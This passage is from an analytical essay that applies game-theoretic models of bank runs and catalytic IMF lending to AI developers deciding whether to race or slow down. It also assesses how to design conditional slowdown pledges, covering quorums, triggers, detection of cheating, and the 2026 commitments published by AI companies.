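In the top row, a loan of 20 removes half of the avoidable defaults and a loan of 40 removes them all, even though a full run would leave the country 80 short. A loan can prevent these defaults without covering a full run because the managers only need the chance of default at the threshold to be low enough.

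In the bottom row, the same money has very little effect. A badly informed IMF protects itself by lending only when its estimate is well above the cut-off. At the cut-off, it lends only one time in six, so a manager there expects, on average, one sixth of the promised amount. A better-informed IMF needs a smaller safety margin, and managers can expect it to lend when their own estimates suggest it should.

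If the managers' employers reward them less for staying in countries that recover, the managers withdraw sooner. This makes the country a worse risk, so the IMF also requires a higher estimate before it lends.

Whether to call this catalytic depends on the definition. Chamley and Pinto (2012), in *Official Bailouts of Sovereigns*, call a loan catalytic only if it draws in enough extra private money to lower the resources a country needs by more than the loan itself. In their model, when creditors' signals are nearly exact, a loan of one billion lowers the requirement by exactly one billion, so they find no catalytic effect, though they do find one when creditors' information differs noticeably. Corsetti and colleagues call a loan catalytic if it leads more creditors to stay at a given level of R. In the example, a country with a return of 0.87 would lose all its creditors without the IMF.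 With 20 available from a well-informed IMF, it keeps all 100 of its private loans and hardly ever needs the 20.

This result depends on private estimates. If everyone knows R exactly, a promise of 20 still shrinks the range in which a run is possible, from 0.80–1.00 to 0.80–0.95. But within the new range, a run and no run are both stable outcomes, and the promise does not affect which one occurs. Only a lender able to cover all 80 could rule out runs in every solvent country.

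A lender can also have more influence by acting first. Small creditors prefer to wait, because none of them can sway the others and each might learn something from what the IMF does. The IMF learns nothing by waiting, and creditors can infer from its decision whether its estimate is above or below its threshold. If they think the IMF is very well informed, they may ignore their own evidence and follow it. This makes a loan more powerful but a refusal more damaging. Corsetti and colleagues caution that this version of the game may have more than one equilibrium.

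A country weak enough to fall below R₁ defaults even with a partial IMF loan, because too many managers have bad estimates.

### When support makes effort worthwhile

Corsetti and colleagues find that bailouts can encourage governments to make painful reforms, even though the usual objection is that governments will count on bailouts and put reforms off. In their model, a government can reform in advance, but doing so hurts it politically. Reform raises the average return on the country's investments without changing how widely returns vary, and outsiders cannot observe the reform.

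A little more support slightly lowers the return below which a country defaults, so it changes the outcome only for a country whose return falls just below the old cut-off. If a return at that point is more likely with reform than without it, the extra support strengthens the incentive to reform. If it is less likely, the support mostly rescues governments that did not reform, which weakens the incentive. Because returns in the model follow bell curves of equal width, more support weakens the incentive when the cut-off is below the midpoint between the average return with reform and the average without it, and strengthens it when the cut-off is above.

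In one of their examples, the average return is 1.25 with reform and 1.20 without, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The midpoint between the two averages is 1.225. The last two columns below show how many percentage points the chance of default falls if support lowers the cut-off by 0.01.

| Default cut-off | Chance of default with reform | Chance of default without reform | Fall with reform | Fall without reform |
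|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 11% | 27% | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| 1.30 | 73% | 89% | 4.3 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the country will probably avoid default with or without reform, and support helps a government most if it hasn't reformed. In the second row, default is likely even after reform, so a government has little reason to accept the political damage of reforming. Support makes the reform more likely to prevent default.

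The amount matters as well. Corsetti and colleagues work through four cases in which the country owes 1.2:

- In two of them, the government stops reforming once the IMF can lend more than about 0.2. National income is highest just below that point in one case. In the other it is highest with a large loan, because runs do more damage than the missing reforms.
- In a third case, the government reforms only for amounts in the middle. With too little support reform looks hopeless, and above 0.4 it looks unnecessary.
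- In the last and weakest economy, only large support gets the government to reform at all.

Despite these results, Corsetti and colleagues expect moral hazard to be the main worry when someone designs a real lending facility.

### Help that draws in effort and help that replaces it

Morris and Shin (2006), in *Catalytic finance*, similarly conclude from a simpler model with a lender, a debtor government and its creditors that bailouts sometimes strengthen the government's incentive to make a costly effort. An earlier version (Morris and Shin 2003) stressed that bailouts sometimes create moral hazard as well. The three parties' decisions can reinforce each other, because the debtor tries harder if its creditors are likely to stay, the creditors are more willing to stay if the debtor tries, and a loan is more likely to succeed if both happen. But if the debtor knows that the lender will be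 unable to refuse, it may rely on the loan instead of making the effort.

In *IMF's Assistance*, Brandes and Schüle (2007) extended the model to a lender that already has money in the country and may add more, and worked out how different debtors respond. The debtor starts with resources *f*, measured as a share of its debt, and can add an effort *e* at a cost of *e*². Avoiding default is worth 1 to the debtor, so its effort never exceeds 1. It defaults if the share of its debt that creditors withdraw exceeds *f* + *e* plus any new loan.

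Suppose that the IMF already holds half the debt and that private creditors stay if they are at least 50 percent sure of being paid. Suppose also that all the signals are nearly exact, but the creditors' are far more precise than the IMF's. The debtor then needs f + e of at least 0.25 to survive without a new loan. The IMF will lend enough to cover any shortfall as long as f + e is at least zero, so a debtor that expects the loan aims for zero instead of 0.25.

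| Debtor's resources *f* | Effort without a new loan | Effort when it expects one | What the help does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | None | None | Nothing, because the debtor defaults anyway |
| −1 to −0.75 | None | Between 0.75 and 1 | Draws in effort and keeps private creditors |
| −0.75 to 0.25 | Enough to reach 0.25 | Enough to reach zero | Replaces up to 0.25 of effort |
| Above 0.25 | None | None | Nothing, because the debtor is safe already |

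Without help, a debtor at −0.8 would need an effort of 1.05 to save itself. This would cost 1.10, which is more than survival is worth, so the debtor gives up and its creditors leave. If it expects help, an effort of 0.8 is enough. This costs only 0.64, so the debtor makes the effort and its creditors stay. A debtor at −0.5 would have saved itself without help by making an effort of 0.75, but the prospect of help cuts its effort to 0.5.

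The useful range in this example is 0.25 wide, and the range where help replaces effort is four times as wide. No other choice of the creditors' required confidence or the lender's existing stake gives a better ratio. With the same creditors, the useful range shrinks to 0.05 if the IMF holds only a tenth of the debt, because it has too little at stake to add much. The range is just as narrow if the IMF holds nine tenths, because few private creditors are left who could run. These widths depend on the assumed cost of effort, and they don't show how many real debtors fall in each range. Still, a lender that cannot tell a debtor at −0.8 from one at −0.5 should expect to replace effort more often than it prompts it, unless it has some reason to think that hopeless-looking debtors are common.

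A well-informed lender can avoid much of this problem. If the IMF's signal is far more precise than the creditors' own, the creditors copy the IMF. It then only has to renew its existing loan to keep them all from withdrawing, and it needs no new money to replace anyone's effort.

*How can the IMF catalyse private capital flows*, a Bank of England working paper, describes a different mechanism, in which the IMF lends below the market rate and this subsidy gives the debtor a reason to work to avoid default. It also notes that actual IMF programs attracted much less private money than planned.

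### From banks and countries to AI developers

None of these models contains an AI developer, so every row of the table below is an analogy.

| Banks and countries | AI developers | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing | Racing | |
| Staying in | Slowing | |
| Return R, which makes staying in more attractive | Danger θ, which makes slowing more attractive | |
| Solvency cut-off | Danger above which slowing is best if the rival slows | 5 |
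| Failure cut-off | Threshold θ\* | 10 |
| Return at which a run can do no harm | Danger at which a developer would slow alone | 50 |
| Loss from selling or breaking off investments early | Cost of slowing alone, c | 5 |
| Central bank or IMF | A backstop that covers part of c | Pays 3 |
| Adjustment effort | A developer's own preparations to make slowing alone less costly | Cut c by 2 |

Suppose a government promises to pay 3 to any developer that slows while its rival races. If both developers are sure of the payment, θ\* falls to 7, and at a danger of 8 both slow. The government then pays nothing, because neither has slowed alone. If each developer thinks there is only an even chance that the government would keep its promise, and that chance doesn't depend on what the rival does, the promise is worth 1.5 and θ\* is 8.5. At a danger of 8, both still race. As with the badly informed IMF,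 a backstop that pays only when its provider judges the danger to be real is worth little if the provider can't see the evidence inside the companies.

The lesson about moral hazard applies less neatly here. Reform makes a country sounder, which makes creditors more willing to stay. But safety research that makes self-accelerating AI less dangerous lowers θ, which makes developers less inclined to slow down. Work that makes slowing down cheaper, such as finding revenue that doesn't depend on the next model, is a closer counterpart to reform.

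Suppose both developers could cut c from 5 to 3 in this way. Without a backstop, θ\* would fall from 10 to 8, so the preparation would help if the danger is between 8 and 10. With the government's promise of 3, the same preparation would lower θ\* from 7 to 5 and help if the danger is between 5 and 7. A joint slowdown saves each developer about 7 in the higher range and about 4 in the lower one. The promise therefore encourages preparation only if a danger between 5 and 7 is at least 1.75 times as likely as one between 8 and 10. If developers expect a danger of about 9, a promise of this size gives them a reason to prepare less.

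Between 2 and 5, the analogy with banks does not help. A bank below the solvency cut-off fails even if every depositor stays, so coordination cannot save it. Developers in that range would benefit from slowing down together, but the gain from racing alone tempts each of them to defect. A fund manager has no such temptation, because withdrawing from a bank that survives only damages the manager's reputation. A backstop that covers only c, however generous, cannot help developers in that range.

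A backstop for AI developers also differs from a central bank because it cannot create the lead time a firm loses by pausing. Rochet and Vives assume that emergency cash costs the central bank nothing, which is a fair simplification for an institution that can create money. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, and speed has a maximum. If a firm pauses for six weeks while its rival runs at that maximum, it can never make up the six weeks unless the rival later slows. A backstop can compensate the firm for lost profits, but it can restore a lost lead only by holding the rival back.

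Holding the rival back lowers θ\* more than paying the slower developer the same amount, because it also reduces the rival's gain from racing alone. If a rule took 2 from the developer that raced and restored 2 of the slower developer's loss, θ\* would fall from 10 to 6, whereas an outside payment of 2 would lower it only to 8. But the developer that expects to lose from the rule has a strong reason to oppose it. Rochet and Vives's model doesn't include this conflict because it has only one bank, so a rescue harms no competitor.

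Finally, frontier developers are few and unequal, unlike the many similar creditors of a bank. The bank in the example survives withdrawals of up to 60 percent of its deposits, but in the two-developer game the danger remains if even one developer races. A backstop that addresses the fear of being the only one to slow down would also do nothing to stop the laggard that Roussel and colleagues describe, which races even if the leader pauses.

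Having few leading AI developers could also help. A small creditor waits because its choice influences nobody, but a leading developer is large enough for rivals to notice, and it may have the best evidence of the danger. By slowing first, it could play part of the IMF's role and prompt others to follow. Its rivals would have to believe that it slowed because of that evidence, not because its next model was late.

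## Writing a pledge to slow if others slow

A developer that slows first and hopes its rivals will follow may end up slowing alone. A conditional pledge avoids this because it takes effect only if the rivals sign too. If the pledge is also binding, it removes the temptation to cheat, so it can work at levels of danger where reassurance has no effect.

### What a binding pledge changes

Suppose A and B can each sign an agreement to slow, which binds both once both have signed and binds neither until then. Assume for now that signing is free and nobody can break the agreement. (In practice this depends on verification, enforcement and competition law.)

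If both sign, each loses 2. If either refuses, they play the original game, in which both race whenever the danger is below 10 and each loses θ. Signing is therefore better whenever θ exceeds d, which lowers the threshold from 10 to 2.

The gain from racing alone (g) and the cost of slowing alone (c) no longer affect the decision, because the agreement rules out outcomes in which only one developer slows. At a danger of 4, A would still race if B merely promised to slow. Under the agreement, B slows only if A does too. A signs because it would lose 2 if both slowed and 4 if both raced.

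Requiring two signatures also gives a developer some protection from its own false alarms. If A's evidence exaggerates the danger, the agreement has no effect unless B is worried enough to sign too. A's signature therefore matters only if B also signs, and B's willingness to sign is itself evidence of danger. If the two have equally good evidence with independent errors, and their signals differ by about one unit as before, this added evidence lowers the threshold a little further, to about 1.6.

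### When signing has a cost

Signing is rarely free. Negotiations take up executives' time, and investors may mark down a company that has agreed it might slow. Call this cost *e*, and suppose a developer pays it even if its rival never signs. With e = 0.5:

1. If the rival signs, signing gains θ − d − e, which is θ − 2.5.
2. If the rival doesn't sign, signing loses e, which is 0.5.
3. At even odds, a developer breaks even when θ = d + 2e, which is 3.

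So the coordination problem comes back on a smaller scale. A developer now needs confidence of e/(θ − d) that its rival will sign. That is 25 percent at a danger of 4 and 8 percent at a danger of 8, where slowing without a pledge took 63 percent. (The prediction of 3 again needs an extreme level of danger at which a developer would sign even if it expected to be the only one, perhaps for the sake of its reputation.)

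The cost counts twice in the formula because a developer may pay it even if the agreement never takes effect. If developers paid it only after the agreement took effect, the threshold would be 2.5, and a developer would no longer have to guess what its rival would do. Expensive steps, such as admitting inspectors or cancelling chip orders, should therefore wait until everyone has signed. If signing cost 4 up front, the threshold would return to 10 and the pledge would have achieved nothing. A bonus for developers who sign a pledge that then fails would lower the threshold.

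### A race in which teams can commit

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges in a race between two teams, with much the same rules as Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. Unsafe development is again faster and more profitable during the race, but it can end in a setback that leaves the winner with nothing.

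If the chance of a setback is 50 percent, two safe teams in this model each earn about 51 points per round, and two unsafe teams each earn about 38.5. But when an unsafe team faces a safe one, the unsafe team earns about 76 and the safe team earns less than 1. As with developers at a danger of 4, both teams would gain from agreeing to be safe, but each would gain more by breaking the agreement.

Han and colleagues simulated 100 teams that tended to copy whatever strategy was doing well. Before two teams raced, they could commit to safe development, and the commitment stood only if both agreed. A team that broke it was then slowed down, either by its partner or by an outside institution, while a team that never committed could take risks without punishment. One available strategy was to commit and then cheat. When safe development was better for both teams but each was tempted to develop unsafely,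 commitments backed by punishment produced more safety than punishment alone.

Voluntary commitments also avoided a drawback of punishing all unsafe development. If the chance of a setback is below 33 percent, both teams do better by taking the risk, so blanket punishment leaves them worse off. To avoid this, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed of development in advance. With voluntary commitments, these teams can decline to commit, much as developers would decline to sign at a danger below 2.

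That argument covers only what happens to the teams. In the model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk, but an AI catastrophe would also hurt people who have no say in whether developers sign. If the public stands to lose more than the developers, a voluntary pledge will take effect too late even if it works as designed.

### Who has to join

A pledge has to cover everyone who could take over the lead while it runs. Suppose the leading developers sign and a group 9 months behind does not. If the leaders stop, the outsiders catch up after 9 months. If the leaders halve their speed, the outsiders take 18 months to catch up, but by then the leaders are still only 9 months behind where they would have been. Either way, the leaders can delay the frontier by no more than their lead over the nearest outsider.

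This limit matters for the plan in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries and whose third is seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But he estimates that the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the second step alone probably couldn't provide that much time. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend on copying US models, because they would then slow down too.

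Developers have to decide a pledge's length and membership together. A six-week pause may need only two or three signatories, while a two-year slowdown needs almost everyone near the frontier. The definition of "near" also has to change during the pledge, because a company that was too far behind to matter at the start may have caught up by the end.

### How many signatures it needs

With more than two developers, the drafters have to choose a quorum, the number of signatures at which the pledge takes effect. A low quorum can leave signatories slowing down while their competitors don't, and a high one lets any holdout stop the pledge from taking effect.

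Extending the running example to five equal developers shows how large these effects are. The developers face a danger of 8, which disappears only if at least four of them slow. A developer that slows loses 2 if all its rivals slow too, plus 0.75 for each rival that races, so a developer slowing alone loses 5 on top of the danger, as before. A racing developer gains 0.75 for each rival that slows, up to 3. In this example, each developer has an 80 percent chance of signing, independently of the others, and any developer not bound by the pledge races.

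| Quorum | Danger removed | Signatories slow but the danger remains | Pledge never takes effect | Average gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 20% | 6% | −1.4 |
| 4 | 74% | 0% | 26% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 2.5 |

A quorum of three is the worst choice here. It removes the danger no more often than a quorum of four, and if exactly three developers sign, each loses 11.5 instead of the 8 it would have lost without a pledge. A developer that expects this outcome is better off not signing.

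With a quorum of four, nobody slows in vain, but one of the five developers can free-ride. If the other four all sign, the fifth gains 3 by staying out and loses 2 by joining. The more confident a developer is that the rest will sign, the more tempting it is to stay out. If the chance that each of the others signs rises from 80 to 90 percent, signing goes from a small gain to an average loss of 1.7.

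A quorum of five removes that temptation, because any developer that stays out blocks the pledge. Every developer that accepts the danger then has good reason to sign. But a developer that puts the danger at 1 will refuse, and one that accepts the danger can still hold out for a better deal. Requiring everyone to sign makes sense when the developers broadly agree about the danger. When one clearly disagrees, the quorum should equal the critical mass, and some other measure has to make staying out less attractive.

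AI developers differ in size, so the number of signatures is a crude measure of how much of the industry a pledge covers. The Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries, together producing at least 55 percent of global emissions, had joined. A pledge to slow could similarly take effect only once its signatories account for a set share of the computing power used for frontier AI.

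Another option is to let each developer set its own quorum. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) had each person state the smallest total number of contributors at which they would contribute. In the five-developer example, a developer could offer to slow if at least four slow in total. The developer can give up 2.75 under this offer, but it never ends up slowing while the danger remains. Reischmann and Oechssler call such offers unexploitable, and prove that if people make only unexploitable offers and keep revising them whenever they can do better, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing.

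An outcome can be efficient without everyone taking part. It would still count as efficient if four developers slowed while the fifth collected its gain of 3. The proof also relies on repeated revision, which suggests leaving a pledge open for several rounds of offers before anything binds, rather than holding a single signing.

All of this assumes the critical mass is known, but for AI nobody knows it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested pledges in a similar situation. Groups of ten people contributed toward a shared target, and everybody lost money if the group fell short. Before contributing, they proposed a group total and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding. When they knew the target was 150 units, groups usually reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty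 about how much they would lose did little to reduce cooperation.

The likely reason is that when the target is known, one person's shortfall makes the whole group fail, whereas when it is unknown, giving a little less only slightly raises the risk of failure. For AI, this suggests that doubt about how many developers must slow could weaken an informal pledge more than doubt about how bad the danger is. A binding pledge would stop signatories from giving less than they promised, but its drafters could still set the quorum too low.

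### What sets it off

Developers may prefer to sign now and slow later, once there is clear evidence of danger. The pledge then needs a trigger that all of them can observe, and they cannot all observe θ. The trigger also has to go off early enough. In the running example, a trigger at a danger of 12 has no effect, because both developers would already have slowed at 10.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. If one developer's model fails, that developer pauses, and the others pause related work once they are told. Either the developer itself or an auditor that tests several companies' models could tell them.

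Because rivals pause too, a company whose model fails a test loses less than it would by pausing alone. But it still has some reason not to look very hard for failures. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and giving an outside body the right to read documents and interview staff.

They leave open how badly a model has to fail to trigger a pause. A pause is disruptive enough to call for a high bar, but a high bar could let a dangerous model through. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that labs should pause after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but people are likely to disagree about which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

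Tests like these measure what a model can do, not whether AI progress is accelerating itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a trigger closer to that, which applies if AI could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means fitting two years' progress into one. If each year's improvement had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, it would have to become equivalent to about an 81-fold increase.

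Anthropic introduced this version of the policy in February 2026 and had revised its definition of the trigger by April. It revised the definition again in July to clarify that the trigger does not apply when AI speeds up research but other factors slow it, so that overall progress is constant. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A company can redefine its own trigger twice in five months, but rivals who sign a joint pledge can't do that, because each would suspect the others of adjusting the definition to suit themselves. Someone independent therefore has to decide whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify who adjudicates, as well as what triggers the pause and what lifts it.

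### What stops, and when it starts again

A pledge that stops only part of the work may cost less, but it also removes less of the danger. If joint slowing costs d and removes a share s of the danger, signing is worthwhile when θ exceeds d/s. A pledge that costs the full 2 but removes only half the danger has a threshold of 4. One that costs 0.5 and removes a tenth of the danger has a threshold of 5, so it is harder to get signed even though it costs less.

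That share can be very small. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining held back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. A pledge aimed at self-acceleration would have to limit the use of AI models in AI research. Amodei has since proposed legislation along these lines, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

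The list in Alaga and Schuett is broader than a halt to training. After a failed test, developers would:

- stop training and fine-tuning the model that failed, and similar models
- stop releasing them
- restrict access to similar models already in use
- stop publishing related research, and perhaps stop doing it

They did not define "similar" or "related", and a developer under pressure would have a strong incentive to read those words narrowly. The third item is also impossible for models whose weights anyone can download, so signatories would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models beforehand.

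Developers must also decide how long the pledge lasts. A fixed term lets them plan for the delay, but it may end before the safety problem is solved, and they can spend the last weeks preparing to speed up again. Alaga and Schuett would have developers resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds. This ties the pause to its purpose, but somebody has to judge whether the thresholds have been met. If every signatory must agree before work resumes, a developer that benefits from the pause can prolong it indefinitely. A short fixed term that lapses unless a quorum renews it would reduce the risk of the pause ending too early or being prolonged by one developer, though each renewal gives developers a new chance to leave.

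The exit rule should follow the same logic as the quorum. If one developer leaves and the number still slowing falls below the critical mass, the others should be free to stop slowing too. Otherwise they would be slowing while too few others do, which the pledge was meant to prevent. They also need notice, because a developer that leaves and announces it a month later can race for that month while the others are still slowing.

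### Commitments, expectations and requests

By these standards, most of the statements that AI companies and their staff have published are incomplete, and some are not pledges at all. In *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist set out the company's plans. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is the July petition signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. A proposal that circulated online in May 2026 would have individual researchers, not companies, pledge to stop work.

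| Text | What it amounts to | Who else must act | Trigger | What stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Expectation | Other developers at or near the frontier, verifiably | Not set | Frontier development, in general terms | Not set |
| Anthropic's policy, when it leads | Commitment | Nobody | Highly capable model, no rival close | Development and release, as needed | Risk contained, or lead lost |
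| Anthropic's policy, when rivals are careful | Commitment | All rivals with highly capable models | Strong evidence of their safety | Development and release, as needed | Anthropic matches their safety |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | Recommendation | An international body | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Request | US government | None | Nothing | Not applicable |
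| Staff walkout, May 2026 | Proposed pledge | Enough researchers across the labs | Number of pledges | Signatories' work on capabilities | After a set number of months |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Proposed scheme | Other frontier developers | Failed safety test | Training, release, access, publication | Safety thresholds met |

Anthropic's two commitments replaced a stronger one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally promised that, whatever its rivals did, it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Kaplan explained that stopping alone while competitors continued wouldn't help anyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

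In the running example, he is right if the rivals would race regardless of what Anthropic did. But a rival that put the danger at 8 and believed the promise would slow too. An unconditional promise exposes the company that makes it, but it also assures rivals that the company will slow, and dropping the promise removes that assurance. At a danger of 8, the exposure is worth accepting only if the rival is at least 63 percent likely to follow. Anthropic evidently thought the likelihood was lower than that, or that the danger was below 8.

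The new commitments cover two situations. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that meets its trigger and sees clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise to slow alone applies when Anthropic would lose little by doing so, and it ends when the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will delay as needed until it matches them.

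Neither commitment applies when one rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is also when a company loses the most by slowing alone. The second commitment in effect holds only if every competitor qualifies, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from it. The company adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that is only a statement of intent.

Both commitments also depend on Anthropic's own reading of the evidence, and its board can change them without asking any rival. They are stronger than the expectation it published in June, but much weaker than the binding agreement that lowers the threshold to 2. As a second condition, the June statement requires verification systems that the company said still had to be built.

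Altman and Pachocki want an international organization that could coordinate leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow frontier development when needed. They don't say what OpenAI would do if its rivals slowed, and the first goal they list for the company is an automated AI researcher. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026), Pachocki went further in September and argued that leading labs should voluntarily pace their development until the industry has safety standards.

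*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Its signatories make no pledge in it, although they include Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The petition may still affect expectations. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

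Of the 2026 texts, only the walkout proposal depends on a quorum. Researchers would promise to leave capabilities work for some months if enough of their peers at seven American and Chinese companies promised the same. The proposal leaves the number of people and months blank, to be settled after a survey of researchers. A public website would show how many had pledged at each company, without naming the companies.

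A quorum based on total signatures across all companies would be risky. If most of the signatures came from one cautious company, the walkout would slow that company while its rivals kept going at full speed, so the quorum would have to apply to each company separately. Researchers who walked out could also lose their jobs, and those on US work visas might have 60 days to find a new sponsor. And as AI does more of the research, a walkout would slow progress less.

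Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September 2026. Like earlier remarks in favor of a joint pause, these endorsements are weak evidence of what each lab would do. Later that month, six AI companies took a more modest step by signing a White House accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

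The only step in Amodei's three-step plan that Anthropic promised to take alone was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. This access wouldn't slow development by itself, but it would help rivals check whether Anthropic was keeping a pledge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had asked for something similar at the start of the month, telling Fortune (2026) that the frontier needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

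## Making a pledge believable and lawful

A binding pledge lowers the threshold from 10 to 2 only if nobody can break it and the law allows it. But a rival could sign and then race in secret, and a US court could treat the agreement as a conspiracy between competitors.

### If the rival might not keep its word

Let *q* be the probability that a rival keeps a pledge it has signed. A developer that would keep its own word faces three possibilities:

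1. If it refuses to sign, both race and it loses θ.
2. If it signs and the rival keeps the pledge, it loses d.
3. If it signs and the rival cheats, it loses θ + c.

Signing is better when qd + (1 − q)(θ + c) < θ, or equivalently when **θ > d + c(1 − q)/q**. In the running example, the threshold for θ is 3.25 if the rival is 80 percent likely to keep the pledge (q = 0.8) and 7 if the chance is 50 percent. If the chance is below about 38 percent, the threshold is above 10 and the pledge is useless, because both developers would slow down at 10 without one.

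The formula takes q as given, but q depends on the rival's own payoffs. When the danger is 4 and q is 80 percent, a developer loses 4 by refusing to sign and 3.4 on average by signing and slowing. If it signs and races in secret, it loses only 1.6. The rival can make the same calculation, so we shouldn't expect it to keep the pledge 80 percent of the time unless something makes cheating less attractive.

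### How long cheating stays hidden

The simplest deterrent to breaking a pledge is that the victim will find out and start racing again. The detection lag is the time between the breach and this response. Suppose that during this lag the cheater gets a fraction δ (delta) of g, the gain from racing alone, and the victim loses the same fraction of c. The cheater then gets −θ + δg and the victim gets −θ − δc. Putting these into the even-odds calculation gives **θ\* = d + δ(g + c)**.

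| Fraction δ | Cheating on an honest rival pays below | Threshold θ\* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (never found) | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0 (found at once) | 2 | 2 |

If the gain builds up evenly over a one-year pledge, δ = 0.25 means that rivals must discover the cheating and respond within three months.

Quick detection reduces both the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated, so it can work at a danger of 4, where reassurance alone fails. It also makes up for a lack of trust. With δ = 0.25, a developer whose rival cheats loses 1.25 instead of 5, so it can sign when the danger is above 3.25 even if its rival is only 50 percent likely to keep the pledge. Without detection, the rival would have to be 80 percent likely to keep it for the same threshold to apply.

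In both formulas, developers choose once. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* showed that when developers can watch and wait, news that arrives moderately fast can backfire if trust is very low.

### When two firms can pace each other without a contract

In their second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), they ask when profit-maximizing firms can slow down together without government help. The firms keep adjusting their speed, up to a maximum of 1, while safety research advances at a constant speed *v* below 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster can strike at any time and, as in *Racing to Ruin*, end both firms' profits for good.

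A firm's profits grow at a rate of α (alpha) when it races and shrink at a rate of β (beta) when its rival does, where α is the larger. Pacing means advancing at the same speed as safety research, which carries no risk. If the rate of disaster above the safe level is a constant λ, two cutoffs separate the outcomes:

- Below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − v)(α − β) and (1 − v)α, both patterns are stable.
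- Above (1 − v)α, pacing is stable and racing is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth two firms get when both race instead of pacing. If the rate of disaster is below this cutoff, both firms prefer to race. The upper cutoff is the growth one firm gives up by slowing to a safe pace while its rival races. If the rate is above this cutoff, a leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, because the risk depends on the leader's model until the follower catches up.

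In the running example, these cutoffs are roughly 2, where a joint slowdown starts to beat a joint race, and 50, where a developer would slow alone. The range between them is wide, and the model does not predict which pattern the firms will settle on within it. A pledge could matter in that range simply by letting each firm know what to expect.

Pacing also requires the leader to hold back until the follower, which keeps racing, has caught up. In one worked example, a leader that tries this against a rival that never slows earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing from the start. The loss is small, but a leader that expects no cooperation will still race to avoid it.

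Once the firms are level, a simple threat can sustain pacing. Both keep to the safe speed unless one breaks away, in which case both race forever. When each firm sees the other's progress immediately and the rate of disaster is not too high, the threat works whenever both firms do better by pacing than by racing together. The δ formula gives the same answer at δ = 0.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less speed. If α = 2, β = 1 and v = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Raising v to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2. In the one-shot game, however, faster safety research makes pacing harder.

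### What hidden models change

Real developers don't see each other's progress immediately, because they use new AI systems internally before releasing them. In a second version of the model, profits and risk arrive only when a firm deploys its AI system, and its progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A firm that breaks away can race for that whole time while its rival continues to pace. Once the rival finds out, both race at the same maximum speed, so the cheater keeps its lead.

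The table applies the model's formula to the same values (α = 2, β = 1, v = 0.5) and discounts future profits at a rate of 3. At a disaster rate of 1, disaster comes after one unit of time on average.

| Rate of disaster | If progress is visible | Longest hidden period that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 units |
| 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 0.27 units |
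| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 units |
| 1.1 | Pacing only | Any length |

Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. At a risk level of 0.6, firms have to learn of each other's progress almost immediately, while at 0.9 they can tolerate a lag nearly seven times as long. But when progress is hidden, firms could still all end up racing at every level of risk, including 1.1, even where they could sustain a slowdown once it started.

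### Why the time to respond shrinks

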